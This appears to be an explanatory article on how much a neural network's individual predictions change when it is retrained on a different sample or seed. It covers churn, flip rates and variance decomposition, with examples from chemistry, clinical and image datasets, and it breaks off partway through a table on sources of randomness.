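# How much a neural network's predictions depend on the training and test split, and how to measure and reduce that dependence

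## What a data split is and why retraining changes predictions

A neural network is a computer model that learns to make predictions from examples. Its developers usually divide a single collection of examples at random, using one part to train the network and holding back another to test it. Training also involves chance. If the developers repeat the process with different random choices, the new network normally has about the same accuracy but gives different answers on a fair number of individual cases.

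Retraining can change many predictions while accuracy stays nearly the same. BACE is a public dataset that records whether each of its molecules blocks beta-secretase, an enzyme that drug makers have targeted in Alzheimer's disease. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, trained the same small network several times on resampled versions of 968 of these molecules and tested each version on the same 242 others. Accuracy averaged 77.9 percent. Two versions typically differed in accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points, or about four molecules, but they gave opposite answers on 16.1 percent of the test set, or about 39 molecules. Most of these disagreements cancel out in the accuracy figures, because one version is right on about 22 molecules where the other is wrong, and the reverse holds for about 17.

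### How developers train and test a network

The input to a network is a list of numbers, called features, that describes one example. For a BACE molecule the features are 2,048 zeros and ones that encode which small chemical fragments it contains. The network multiplies the features by adjustable numbers, the weights, and adds up the products. It then replaces negative totals with zero and passes the results to a further layer with weights of its own. In the notation of Bertsimas, Villalobos Carballo and colleagues (2021), in *Holistic Deep Learning*, a network with one intermediate layer is

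z₁ = W₁x + b₁, followed by z₂ = W₂[z₁]⁺ + b₂

where x is the list of features, the W's and b's are the weights, and [ ]⁺ is the step that removes negative values. The last layer has one output per class, and the class with the largest output is the prediction. A standard formula also turns the outputs into probabilities.

The loss measures how badly the network fits the examples. In classification it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class, averaged over the training examples. The loss on a single example is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 2.30 when it is 0.1.

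A training run starts from small random weights. The training program takes a batch of examples (64 molecules in the BACE case), calculates which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, moves all the weights slightly, and goes on to the next batch. The BACE networks went through their training data 30 times. Fitting one network by minimising its average loss on the training set is standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation. The random elements are the starting weights, the order of the examples and, in some networks, dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. A computer generates all of these from one number, the seed. A developer can normally reproduce a run by using the same seed, data, software and hardware, but changing the seed produces a different network.

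A split divides one dataset into a training set, a validation set and a test set. Developers fit the network's weights on the training set, use the validation set to choose settings such as the size of the layers, and score the finished network on the test set. They have to keep the test examples out of the first two steps because a large network can memorise the examples it trains on. For example, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, held back 20 percent of each tabular dataset for testing and a tenth of the remainder for validation.

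Researchers rarely have a second training set to see how it would change a model's predictions, so they often use bootstrap samples instead. A bootstrap sample is a dataset of the original size, drawn from the original with replacement. Some examples occur several times and others are missing, so a sample contains about 63 percent of the distinct examples. For BACE, that is about 610 of the 968 molecules, and two such samples share about 40 percent of the original molecules.

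### Three questions that retraining mixes together

If a developer shuffles the data, draws a new split and trains again, the outcome may differ because the training and test examples have changed, and probably the random seed too. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, treated these as three separate sources of variation and wrong labels in the test data as a fourth.

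A model's predictions can change when it is trained on different examples. In *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, Riley and Collins (2023) built a model to predict death within 30 days of a heart attack, using data from 300 patients, 21 of whom had died. They then rebuilt it on bootstrap samples of those patients. For a patient whose original estimated risk was 0.5, the rebuilt models gave estimates from 0.1 to 0.8. When they used all 40,830 patients in the dataset, the estimates changed by less than 0.003 on average. The model was a logistic regression, which has in effect one best solution for a given dataset and needs no random starting point, so the whole spread comes from which patients were in the sample.

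Changing only the random seed can change a network's test accuracy. *A feature pyramid classifier for Trypanosoma cruzi in smartphone blood smear microscopy* describes a network for finding the parasite that causes Chagas disease. Retraining it with five seeds gave test accuracies from 82.6 to 89.5 percent. Other networks are much less sensitive. *Identification of chemical features for improved outer membrane permeation in mycobacteria* reports very similar results from 50 seeds and takes this as validation of the model's robustness. That is reasonable for the seed, but varying only the seed cannot show how a different set of training compounds would have affected the results, and a reader who takes "robust" to cover both will be misled.

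A network's test score depends on which examples were held out for testing, even if the network is never retrained. If a classifier's true accuracy is 78 percent, it will usually score between 73 and 83 percent on random test sets of 242 molecules. Measures of disagreement also depend on the split. When Prastalo and Jablonka repeated the BACE experiment on three different splits, the disagreement was 12.5, 16.1 and 18.1 percent. Each new split also changed the pool of training molecules, so the test set may not explain all of this variation.

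The BACE figure at the start combines the effects of training data and seed, because each network had its own bootstrap sample and random start. All the networks had the same test set. It matters whether a developer has varied the training data, the seed or the test set, because the remedies differ. A larger test set gives a more precise score, but it doesn't make a patient's estimated risk depend any less on who else was in the training data.

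### How two models with the same score can disagree

In a simple example, ten test cases each belong to class + or class −, and two models each classify eight of them correctly.

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct class | + | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − | − |
| Model A | + | + | **−** | + | + | − | − | **+** | − | − |
| Model B | + | + | + | + | **−** | − | − | − | − | **+** |

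Model A is wrong on cases 3 and 8, and model B is wrong on cases 5 and 10. Both score 80 percent, but they disagree on four of the ten cases. Researchers call the share of test examples on which two trained models predict different classes churn, and here it is 40 percent. If both models had been wrong on the same two cases, churn would be zero but both would still score 80 percent, so accuracy alone doesn't show how much two models disagree.

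Less accurate models can disagree more often. Wherever two models disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so churn cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) states that if the original model has error rate R and its replacement has an error rate of at most R + ε, the replacement can change at most a share 2R + ε of the predictions.

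For BACE the ceiling is about 44 percent. If the two networks made their mistakes independently, they would disagree on about 34 percent of molecules. The observed 16.1 percent is less than half of that, so the networks share most of their mistakes. A typical pair of networks agrees on the wrong answer for about 14 percent of the test molecules, and comparing their predictions would not reveal those errors. Prastalo and Jablonka warn that low churn does not mean the predictions are correct.

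### Why many different networks fit the same data

The BACE network has roughly 590,000 weights, and its developers had 968 labelled molecules to train it on. The loss depends only on the outputs for the training molecules, and an enormous number of weight settings give nearly the same loss. Some of these settings give identical outputs for every molecule. For example, swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, changes no output. Other settings give similar predictions for the training molecules but different predictions for new ones, particularly those near the boundary between the classes.

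Many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman (2001) named this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give very different accounts of the same event. His simplest example is a regression that may use any five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and many usually fit within 1 percent of the best but differ in which variables appear to matter. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

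Later work gives this a formal definition. The Rashomon set is the set of all models of a given kind whose loss is within a chosen tolerance of the best one:

loss(f) ≤ lowest loss + ε

The loss that defines the set differs between papers. Marx and colleagues count errors on the training data, while Apicella and colleagues count errors on the test data, so the two sets may contain different models. A problem has predictive multiplicity if models in such a set give conflicting predictions for some examples.

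Marx and colleagues construct a case in which the conflict is as large as the bound allows. It has 100 points in four groups of 25, arranged so that no straight line separates the classes. Four linear classifiers tie for the best accuracy, 75 percent, each getting a different group wrong. Any two of them disagree on 50 points, and all four never agree on a point. More data of the same kind would not break the tie, but a more flexible type of model could separate the classes. Noise has a similar effect, and *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) gives the prediction of reoffending as a typical noisy task. If people with the same recorded features later behave differently, every model must get some of them wrong, and many different sets of errors give about the same accuracy.

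On ProPublica's COMPAS dataset, which contains real data about reoffending, Marx and colleagues found a linear model that was only 1 percent less accurate than the best one but gave conflicting predictions for over 17 percent of people. For 44 percent of people, at least one competing model would change the prediction. Both figures come from a deliberate search for the models that disagree most, so they aren't comparable to the BACE figure, which is an average over ordinary retrainings. Apicella and colleagues trained 100 neural networks per setting on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The standard deviation of accuracy was at most half a percentage point, yet for up to about half of the test images, at least two of the near-best networks disagreed. This counts disagreement between any pair, so two networks picked at random would disagree on fewer images.

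Two models can also give different probabilities while predicting the same class. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) describes two classifiers that make all the same yes-or-no predictions, though one puts a person's risk at 9.3 percent and the other at 40.0 percent. Churn would be zero here, but the difference would still matter if a doctor or a lender acts on the percentage.

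A Rashomon set is defined for one dataset. Retraining with a new seed usually picks another model from the same set, whereas a new training sample changes the loss and therefore the set. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) uses the term in its title for this second kind of variation, which arises when the data are collected, before anyone chooses a model.

### Who is affected

Differences between predictions matter to patients when their risk estimates fall near a treatment threshold. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, built models for deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg, from 6,087 patients with suspected clots. Three of the models were equally good at ranking patients by risk. For one patient, a form of logistic regression gave a probability of 0.028 and a neural network gave 0.012, on either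 side of the threshold of 0.02. The researchers held the data fixed and varied the modelling technique, which is a further source of disagreement besides seed and sample.

Chemists who use a model to decide which molecules to make or test next look mainly at the top of its ranking. On BACE, two retrained networks shared on average only about four of their ten highest-ranked molecules. About nine in ten of the molecules picked were active, so either list would have been useful, but the choice of network would have changed most of the compounds a laboratory spent its budget on.

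A service's predictions can change each time it updates its model. Dietterich gives the example of a junk-mail filter that periodically retrains on the messages its user has flagged. Its accuracy may stay the same while messages that used to reach the inbox start going to the junk folder.

### The different meanings of "stability"

Researchers use "stability" for several of these things, and two results about it may have little to do with each other.

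| Who uses it | What changes | What they compare |
|---|---|---|
| Breiman | A small part of the data, or how the model is built | The form of the resulting model |
| Riley and Collins | The sample used to develop the model | Estimated risks |
| Prastalo and Jablonka | The training sample, along with the seed | The predicted class of each example |
| Yusufujiang and colleagues | The modelling technique | Each patient's estimated probability |
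| Bertsimas and colleagues | The division into training and validation data | The worst accuracy over the splits |
| Apicella and colleagues | Sources of randomness in training | Which features explain a prediction |

Even within one row, "stability" can mean several things. Riley and Collins distinguish the stability of the average estimated risk, the whole distribution of risks, the risks in subgroups, and the risk for an individual. In their simulation with 5,000 patients, the average estimated risk stayed between 0.49 and 0.51 in 95 percent of the models, but the estimate for a person with a true risk of 0.5 could be off by about 0.1.

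## Retraining a network and measuring how far its predictions disagree

To find out how much retraining changes a network's predictions, a developer can train the network several times and compare the answers that the different versions give for the same test examples. The procedure has six steps:

1. Set aside a test set and keep it fixed.
2. Decide what will vary between the runs: the training examples, the seed, or both.
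3. Train the network B times.
4. Store the predictions in a table with one row for each test example and one column for each run.
5. Calculate measures of disagreement from the table.
6. Estimate how precise those measures are.

*Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Miller and Blume, 2026) uses this layout for models that estimate a patient's risk. Each table holds estimates for 10,000 test patients from 100 runs. A row shows the range of risks one patient might have received, and comparing two columns shows how many patients two models disagree on. Storing probabilities as well as predicted classes is best, because some measures need them and a hospital may later change its treatment threshold.

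The test set has to stay the same across runs because predictions are compared example by example. If a developer drew a new 80/20 split of the BACE molecules for each run, only about 48 of the 242 test molecules would also be in the next test set. The next network would have trained on the other 194, so its predictions for those would partly reflect memorised labels.

Results from a fixed test set may be peculiar to those examples. A developer can check this by repeating the procedure on a few different splits and comparing the results. Prastalo and Jablonka did so with three splits of each of their nine chemistry datasets. On eight of them, churn varied by two percentage points or less across the splits, so the 5.6-point range on BACE was unusual.

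### Where the new training data come from

Ideally, each run would use a fresh sample from the same population, because the aim is to measure how predictions would differ if the developer had collected different data. This is easy in a simulation. Riley and Collins generated 1,000 training sets, fitted a model to each, and applied all the models to the same 100,000 simulated people. With 100 people in each training set, one person whose true risk was about 0.5 received estimates from 0.14 to 0.85.

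With a large real dataset, a developer can come close to this by drawing subsamples without replacement. Miller and Blume drew 500 or 5,000 patients at a time from the heart-attack data that Riley and Collins also used. If about 30,000 patients were available for training, two samples of 500 would share about eight patients, and two samples of 5,000 would share about 800. The larger samples are less independent, so the measured disagreement between models trained on them will be slightly too low. Subsampling also measures the stability of a model trained on 500 or 5,000 patients, and a model trained on all the available patients will usually be more stable.

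With a small dataset, developers usually rely on bootstrap samples as an imperfect substitute for fresh data. Each sample leaves out some of the original examples, which tends to increase disagreement, but any two samples share many examples, which tends to reduce it. Developers can't tell from a single dataset how nearly these two effects cancel.

Riley and Collins apply their bootstrap models to the patients in the original dataset, without holding back a separate test set. This uses scarce data well and does little harm with a regression on seven predictors. It is riskier with a large network, because about 40 percent of the patients are in both training samples for any two runs, and two networks that have memorised a patient's outcome will give matching predictions for that patient. A separate test set avoids this problem.

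Drawing a new split changes both the training and test examples. Repeated splits show how widely a test score may vary, but they are a poor way to measure churn, because few examples are in both test sets and two random training sets that each contain 80 percent of the data share about 80 percent of their examples.

### Whether to tune the settings again in each run

Riley and Collins advise repeating every step of the original model building in each bootstrap sample, including choosing predictors and tuning settings, because these choices also depend on the data and can add a good deal of instability. *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* contains the same advice.

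One of their examples is a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, built from data on 752 heart-attack patients. With shallow trees of a fixed depth, the bootstrap models' estimates differed from the original model's by 0.019 on average. In a second version, they held back 300 patients to correct the forest's probabilities, and split the patients again at random in every bootstrap sample. The average difference rose to 0.045, mainly because fewer patients were left to build the forest. Tuning the forest's settings automatically also made its predictions less stable than fixing the depth in advance.

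Prastalo and Jablonka kept the network's size, learning rate and number of training passes the same in all runs, so their churn figures don't include any instability from tuning. This approach suits a company that regularly retrains an existing model with settings it has already chosen. A research group that would tune its model afresh on new data should tune it in every run, even though this multiplies the computation required.

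### Measures based on the predicted class

Churn compares two columns of the table. For runs a and b and n test examples, Banerjee, Cannon and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks*, define it as

churn(a, b) = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ŷₐ(xᵢ) ≠ ŷ_b(xᵢ)]

where ŷₐ(xᵢ) is the class that run a predicts for example i, and 1[ ] equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. With more than two runs, researchers usually report the average over all pairs.

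The flip rate compares the entries within a row. Miller and Blume call it the empirical decision flip rate, or eDFR, and use it for decisions such as whether a patient's risk is above a treatment threshold:

eDFR(xᵢ) = (number of pairs of runs that disagree on xᵢ) ÷ (B(B − 1)/2)

Suppose seven of ten runs predict "positive" for a molecule and three predict "negative". Ten runs make 45 pairs, and 7 × 3 = 21 of these disagree, so the flip rate is 21/45, or 0.47. This is close to the maximum for two classes and ten runs, which is 25/45, or 0.56. The maximum approaches 0.5 as the number of runs grows. The average flip rate over all test examples equals the average churn over all pairs of runs, because both count the same disagreements.

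*Empirical Evidence of the Hidden Costs of Overparameterization* uses "decision-flip rate" differently, to mean the share of people whose decision changes at all across the runs. If 99 models recommend treating a patient and one does not, that patient's eDFR is only 0.02, but the patient counts fully toward this share.

Ambiguity is similar to that second measure. It is the share of test examples on which at least two models in a Rashomon set disagree:

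ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[some two models in the set give xᵢ different classes]

For linear models, Marx and colleagues could search for a competing model that changes a given prediction. Nobody can search all the near-best neural networks this way, so *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) reports ambiguity across 100 trained networks. On the COMPAS data about reoffending, ambiguity was 38 percent. This is a lower limit, because near-best networks outside those 100 might change other predictions.

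Label entropy is useful when there are many classes. Datta, Nandi and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Mitigating Local Instability in Deep Neural Networks*, define it for one example as

label entropy = −Σₖ (nₖ/B) ln(nₖ/B)

where nₖ is the number of runs that predict class k. It is zero if all the runs agree, even on a wrong answer, and grows as the predictions spread over more classes. If 90 percent of runs choose one class and two other classes get 5 percent each, it is 0.39.

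The table shows how the three measures treat one example with two classes and ten runs.

| Runs predicting "positive" | Flip rate | Label entropy | Counts towards ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 9 of 10 | 0.20 | 0.33 | Yes |
| 7 of 10 | 0.47 | 0.61 | Yes |
| 5 of 10 | 0.56 | 0.69 | Yes |

Datta and colleagues trained a small language model 50 times to sort voice assistant requests into 18 topics, changing only the seed. All 50 versions put "funny joke" in the same topic, but across the versions "start house cleanup" was put in seven different ones. For "search for gluten free menus", 28 versions predicted lists, 18 predicted takeaway, and the other four each predicted a different topic, with only one predicting the correct topic, cooking. The flip rate for this request is 0.57 and the label entropy is about 1.0. Yet the probability of "cooking" had a standard deviation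 of only 0.06, because it was low in most runs. A developer who looked only at that standard deviation would have thought the prediction was fairly stable.

### Measures based on probabilities

The empirical prediction interval width, or ePIW, is the width of the range that contains the middle 95 percent of one person's estimated risks:

ePIW(xᵢ) = 97.5th percentile − 2.5th percentile of the B estimates for xᵢ

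Miller and Blume used it to compare types of model in a simulation with 500 training patients per run. For patients with a true risk between 0.4 and 0.5, the average width was 0.26 for a logistic regression and 0.49 for a network with two hidden layers. The two models were almost equally accurate, at 73.4 and 73.0 percent. With 5,000 training patients, the widths fell to 0.08 and 0.15.

A prediction can have a wide interval and still lead to a stable decision. In the heart-attack data, the treatment threshold was about 0.07, and the networks' estimates varied most for patients at high risk. If a patient's estimate moves between 0.2 and 0.5, it stays above the threshold and the flip rate is zero. A much smaller movement around 0.07 would change the decision, so it is best to report interval width and flip rate together.

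Riley and Collins use a different summary, the mean absolute prediction error. It is the average distance between a patient's estimate from the original model, p̂(xᵢ), and the estimates from the B bootstrap models:

MAPE(xᵢ) = (1/B) Σ_b |p̂_b(xᵢ) − p̂(xᵢ)|

This calculation suits a developer who has already chosen a model and wants to know how much its estimates depend on the data used to develop it. The word "error" can mislead because the calculation doesn't use the patient's true risk.

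Symmetric KL compares two whole probability distributions, p and q:

symmetric KL = ½ [Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ) + Σₖ qₖ ln(qₖ/pₖ)]

Symmetric KL is zero if the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. For the two classifiers that put the same person's risk at 9.3 and 40.0 percent, it is 0.29, although churn is zero. If the two risks are 40 and 60 percent, the predicted class changes but symmetric KL is only 0.08. Churn is therefore more relevant when people act only on the predicted class, and symmetric KL when they use the probabilities, for example to rank molecules.

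Accuracy and churn can miss differences between networks. Banerjee and colleagues trained 100 small networks to tell two kinds of photograph apart and compared each with the average of the others. Two networks with similar accuracy and churn could differ in how often they were unsure, and the researchers suggest that the less certain one may be easier to fool with altered images.

### How churn is related to accuracy

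Churn is at most the sum of the two models' error rates and at least the difference between their accuracies. To derive the lower limit, let a be the share of test examples that only the first model gets right, and b the share that only the second gets right. The models disagree on all of these examples, so churn is at least a + b. The difference in accuracy is |a − b|, which cannot exceed a + b.

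These limits can be far apart. On the chemistry dataset with the highest churn, which concerns the heat stability of porous crystals, average accuracy was 71.8 percent and two networks typically differed in accuracy by 1.5 points. Churn could have been anywhere from about 1.5 to 56 percent, and it was 21.8 percent.

### Estimating the error rate from disagreement

Churn can be measured without knowing the correct classes, so it would be useful if it could also be used to estimate how often a network is wrong. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* that it often can for common image classifiers. They trained 100 networks on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10 in each of several conditions. When the networks had different training images and different starting weights, they were wrong on 33.6 percent of test images on average and disagreed on 34.8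 percent. When only the starting weights differed, the figures were 33.7 and 30.7 percent.

Jiang and colleagues proved that expected disagreement equals expected test error if the collection of possible runs is calibrated. Calibration means that if 80 percent of runs predict "positive" for each example in a group, 80 percent of the examples in that group are positive, and that the same holds for every other percentage and class.

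Two randomly chosen runs disagree on an example in this group if one predicts "positive" and the other "negative", which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. A random run is wrong with probability 0.2 on the 80 percent of examples that are positive and with probability 0.8 on the 20 percent that are negative, so the expected error rate is also 0.32. In general, both quantities are 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of runs that predict "positive", so they are also equal when averaged over all the groups in the test set. They can differ on a single example. If all the runs agree on a wrong answer, disagreement is zero and the error rate is 100 percent.

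The proof shows what would make the equality fail, but not when networks will be calibrated. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, argue that the calibration condition is so strong that the equality follows from it almost immediately. They tested 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration was worse on images where the networks disagreed more, and worse still on a test set that included images from another source. Developers would most want a warning in these cases. Checking calibration requires labelled examples, and anyone who has those can measure the error rate directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and their tests on new kinds of picture gave mixed results. The equality failed, for instance, when networks trained on photographs had to classify sketches.

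The chemistry results also show that churn does not always equal the error rate. Churn was lower on all nine datasets, by between about a quarter and a half. On one of the two datasets on whether molecules cross from the blood into the brain, the networks were wrong on 16.2 percent of test molecules and disagreed on 8.5 percent, so using churn to estimate the error rate would have given about half the true value. Comparing retrained networks reveals unstable predictions, but it is not a safe replacement for labelled test data.

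### Churn on nine chemistry datasets

Prastalo and Jablonka began with 17 datasets and aimed to keep those with at least 60 test examples on which the network did five points better than always predicting the most common class. Nine remained. They list another dataset, on removing solvent from porous crystals, as missing the five-point threshold, but by their own figures its network passed by a wide margin. For each dataset they fixed a test set, drew ten bootstrap samples from the remaining data, trained a network on each sample, and compared all 45 pairs of networks.

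| Dataset and what the network predicts | Training examples | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy difference (points) | Churn (%) | Symmetric KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DILI: liver injury | 304 | 72.4 | 4.1 | 16.8 | 0.75 |
| CYP2D6: breakdown by a liver enzyme | 427 | 75.2 | 4.2 | 13.3 | 0.64 |
| Pgp: blocking of a transport protein | 780 | 84.2 | 2.0 | 10.3 | 0.51 |
| BACE: blocking of beta-secretase | 968 | 77.9 | 1.8 | 16.1 | 0.75 |
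| TADF: a property of light-emitting molecules | 1,007 | 80.6 | 1.3 | 12.7 | 0.40 |
| MOF-thermal: heat stability of porous crystals | 1,251 | 71.8 | 1.5 | 21.8 | 0.38 |
| BBB-Martins: passage into the brain | 1,300 | 86.7 | 1.7 | 8.0 | 0.50 |
| BBBP: passage into the brain | 1,305 | 83.8 | 1.5 | 8.5 | 0.47 |
| AMES: mutations in bacteria | 4,658 | 77.9 | 1.6 | 15.2 | 1.12 |

Churn ranged from 8.0 to 21.8 percent, while two networks' accuracies typically differed by only 1.3 to 4.2 points. Other overall scores sometimes differed more than accuracy did. On CYP2D6, recall (the share of actual positives that the network finds) differed by 10.5 points between two runs, which was still less than the churn of 13.3 percent.

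The datasets with the most churn did not always have the largest changes in probability. MOF-thermal had the highest churn and the lowest symmetric KL, which suggests that many of its crystals lie close to the boundary between the classes, where a small shift in probability can change the predicted class. AMES had less churn but by far the highest symmetric KL.

More training data reduced churn only modestly. AMES had 15 times as many training examples as DILI and nearly as much churn. When Prastalo and Jablonka trained on different amounts of the BACE data, churn was 18.2 percent with 200 molecules, 14.9 percent with 800 and 16.1 percent with all 968. They suggest that churn may level off above zero. The evidence for this is weak, because churn did not rise between 800 and 968 molecules on one of the three splits they tried.

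Predictions for the rarer class were much less stable on the three most unbalanced datasets. In BBB-Martins, 22 percent of test molecules do not pass into the brain. Churn was 18.0 percent for these and 5.2 percent for the rest. The figures for BBBP were 15.7 and 6.4 percent. On CYP2D6, churn was 25.1 percent for the molecules that the enzyme breaks down and 8.2 percent for the others, though the first group had only about 32 test molecules. On BACE, where the classes are more even, the figures were 16.6 and 15.8 percent. Developers should report churn for each class separately, because overall churn can be low mainly because most of the test set belongs to the easier class.

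Retrained networks also disagree when they predict a number, such as a molecule's solubility, rather than a yes-or-no answer. On three datasets of this kind, the predictions of two retrained networks differed on average by 42 to 57 percent of their typical error.

### The earlier work in medicine

Medical statisticians made such checks before chemists did. Riley and Collins mention early work by Altman and Andersen, who used bootstrap samples to put an interval around each patient's estimated risk and found it much wider than the interval from the original model alone. Riley and Collins recommend that anyone developing a clinical model build at least 200 bootstrap models and plot their estimates for each patient against the original model's estimate.

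For a model built from data on only 300 heart-attack patients, the average difference between the bootstrap estimates and the original estimate reached 0.17 for some patients. With the full dataset, the average difference did not exceed about 0.02 for any patient.

Predictions remained unstable even with a sample of the recommended size. Riley and Collins fitted a lasso, a form of regression that reduces or removes the influence of weak predictors, to data from 752 patients, which was enough for a model with seven predictors by their own formula. For patients with an original estimated risk of 0.4, the bootstrap estimates still ranged from about 0.2 to 0.6. This instability would have been hard to see from an overall score. The c-statistic, which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, stayed between about 0.74 and 0.79. The estimates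 were also somewhat less stable for women, with an average difference of 0.027 compared with 0.017 for men, perhaps because women had slightly higher estimated risks.

These models were regressions and random forests, so the figures do not apply directly to neural networks. Miller and Blume's comparison suggests that networks trained on similarly small samples would usually be less stable.

### How precise the measures are

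Ten runs give 45 pairs, but not 45 independent measurements. Each run belongs to nine pairs, and one unusual network will raise the churn in all nine. Prastalo and Jablonka calculated their intervals by resampling the pairs, as though they were independent, and obtained 15.6 to 16.7 percent for BACE. Such an interval is likely to be too narrow. If v is the variance of churn from pair to pair, and r is the correlation between two pairs that have a run in common, the variance of the average is

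(v/45) × (1 + 16r)

If the correlation r is 0.1, the interval should be about 1.6 times as wide. If r is 0.5, its maximum, the interval should be three times as wide. A developer can account for this correlation by resampling whole runs, or by leaving out one run at a time and measuring how much the average changes.

Such an interval still applies only to one test set. With 242 test molecules, the choice of molecules could add up to about three points of uncertainty in either direction. Churn on the other two BACE splits fell well outside the published interval. Generalising beyond the test set requires resampling its examples too, or repeating the procedure on several splits.

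### How many runs are needed

The number of runs needed depends on what the developer wants to measure. Average churn needs the fewest because it averages over many examples. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Jiang and colleagues, disagreement between pairs of networks had a standard deviation of only about two percentage points, so even a single pair gave a fair estimate of the average.

Estimating a single example's flip rate takes many more runs. If one run in ten would predict a different class for a molecule, there is a 35 percent chance that ten runs will all agree and the molecule will look stable. With 100 runs the chance is negligible. Estimating interval widths also takes many runs, because the widths depend on the most extreme estimates. With 100 runs, only two or three estimates lie beyond each end of a 95 percent range. With 200 runs there are five, which is a good reason to follow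 Riley and Collins's minimum.

Ambiguity can keep rising as runs are added, and it never falls, because an example stays ambiguous once any run has disagreed on it. If one run in a hundred would change the prediction for an example, that example has a 10 percent chance of counting as ambiguous after ten runs and a 63 percent chance after 100. Ambiguity figures are therefore comparable only if they come from the same number of runs.

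Apicella and colleagues tested how many trained networks they needed to estimate the share whose accuracy was within a set distance of the best. They repeatedly drew groups of different sizes from their trained networks, across 80 combinations of dataset and training conditions. The typical standard deviation of the estimate was 0.097 with ten networks, 0.046 with 50 and 0.032 with 100. This roughly matches sampling theory, in which the standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of networks, so halving it takes four times as many. They settled on 100, which their test supports for estimating this share, but they did not repeat the test for ambiguity or flip rates.

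For a large model, even ten runs may take too much compute. Datta and colleagues suggest training the network once, recording its predictions after each training step, and calculating label entropy across the steps. On both of their datasets, the requests whose predicted topic kept changing during one run were largely the same ones that changed between runs. The method identifies predictions that are sensitive to the seed and takes little more compute than one training run. However, the training data stay the same throughout, so the method has not been shown to find predictions that would change with a new sample of training data.

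## Finding which source of randomness causes the disagreement

Measures such as churn show how much retrained networks disagree, but not why. Six things commonly differ between training runs.

| Source | What changes | How to hold it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Training sample | Which examples the network learns from | Use the same training set |
| Starting weights | The random values at the start of training | Fix the seed |
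| Example order | Which examples share a batch, and when the network sees them | Fix the seed |
| Dropout | Which units are off at each step | Fix the seed |
| Data augmentation | Random alterations to the training examples, such as flipping a photograph left to right | Fix the seed |
| Rounding | The last digits of the hardware's calculations | Use slower, repeatable calculations |

A developer can give each seeded source of randomness its own seed and change one seed at a time. Seeds don't control rounding, which can differ between runs because graphics processors add many numbers at once and the order of the additions can vary, changing the last digits of the total. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) reports a test in which this changed the output of one operation by 0.003 percent. Making the calculations repeatable removes the difference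 but slows training by about 15 percent.

### Separating the effect of the sample from that of the seed

Let f be the prediction for one test example, such as the probability that a molecule is active. If S is the training sample and r is the seed, the variance of f over retrainings is

Var(f) = Var_S( E_r[f | S] ) + E_S( Var_r[f | S] )

The sample term, Var_S( E_r[f | S] ), is the variance between samples after averaging the predictions over seeds. The seed term, E_S( Var_r[f | S] ), is the variance between seeds on the same sample, averaged over samples. The two terms add up to the total variance.

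To estimate both terms, a developer can train networks on several samples, using the same several seeds with each sample. Statisticians call this a crossed design. The table gives invented predictions for one molecule from 12 networks.

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample A | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.0036 |
| Sample B | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.0016 |
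| Sample C | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.0039 |
| Sample D | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.0009 |

The seed term is the average of the last column, 0.0025. The variance of the four row averages is 0.0141, but this slightly overstates the sample term because an average over three seeds contains a third of the seed variance. Subtracting 0.0025/3 leaves 0.0133. The two terms sum to 0.0158, of which the sample accounts for 84 percent and the seed for 16 percent.

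The subtraction assumes that no seed pushes the prediction the same way on every sample. That seems reasonable here, since the averages for the three seeds are all between 0.49 and 0.52. A bigger weakness is that four samples give a very rough estimate for a single molecule. If the row averages follow a normal distribution, their true variance could be from about a third of the estimate to 14 times the estimate. Averaging the two terms over the whole test set helps, and so does using extra runs to add samples before adding seeds.

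Churn splits in the same way. With two classes, the chance that two networks disagree on an example is twice the variance of a prediction coded as 0 or 1. It follows that

seed share of churn = churn when only the seed changes ÷ churn when the sample and seed both change

The seeds-only figure should be an average over several samples. The formula also holds for more than two classes. For the CIFAR-10 networks Jiang and colleagues trained, the churn figures given earlier (30.7 and 34.8 percent) suggest that the starting weights alone could account for about 88 percent of the disagreement.

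### How training amplifies tiny differences

Summers and Dinneen showed early on that very different sources of randomness can have nearly the same effect. For each source, they trained a 14-layer network 100 times on CIFAR-10, varying only that source. The networks were about 90 percent accurate.

| What changed | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Churn (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7 |
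| Example order | 0.25 | 10.6 |
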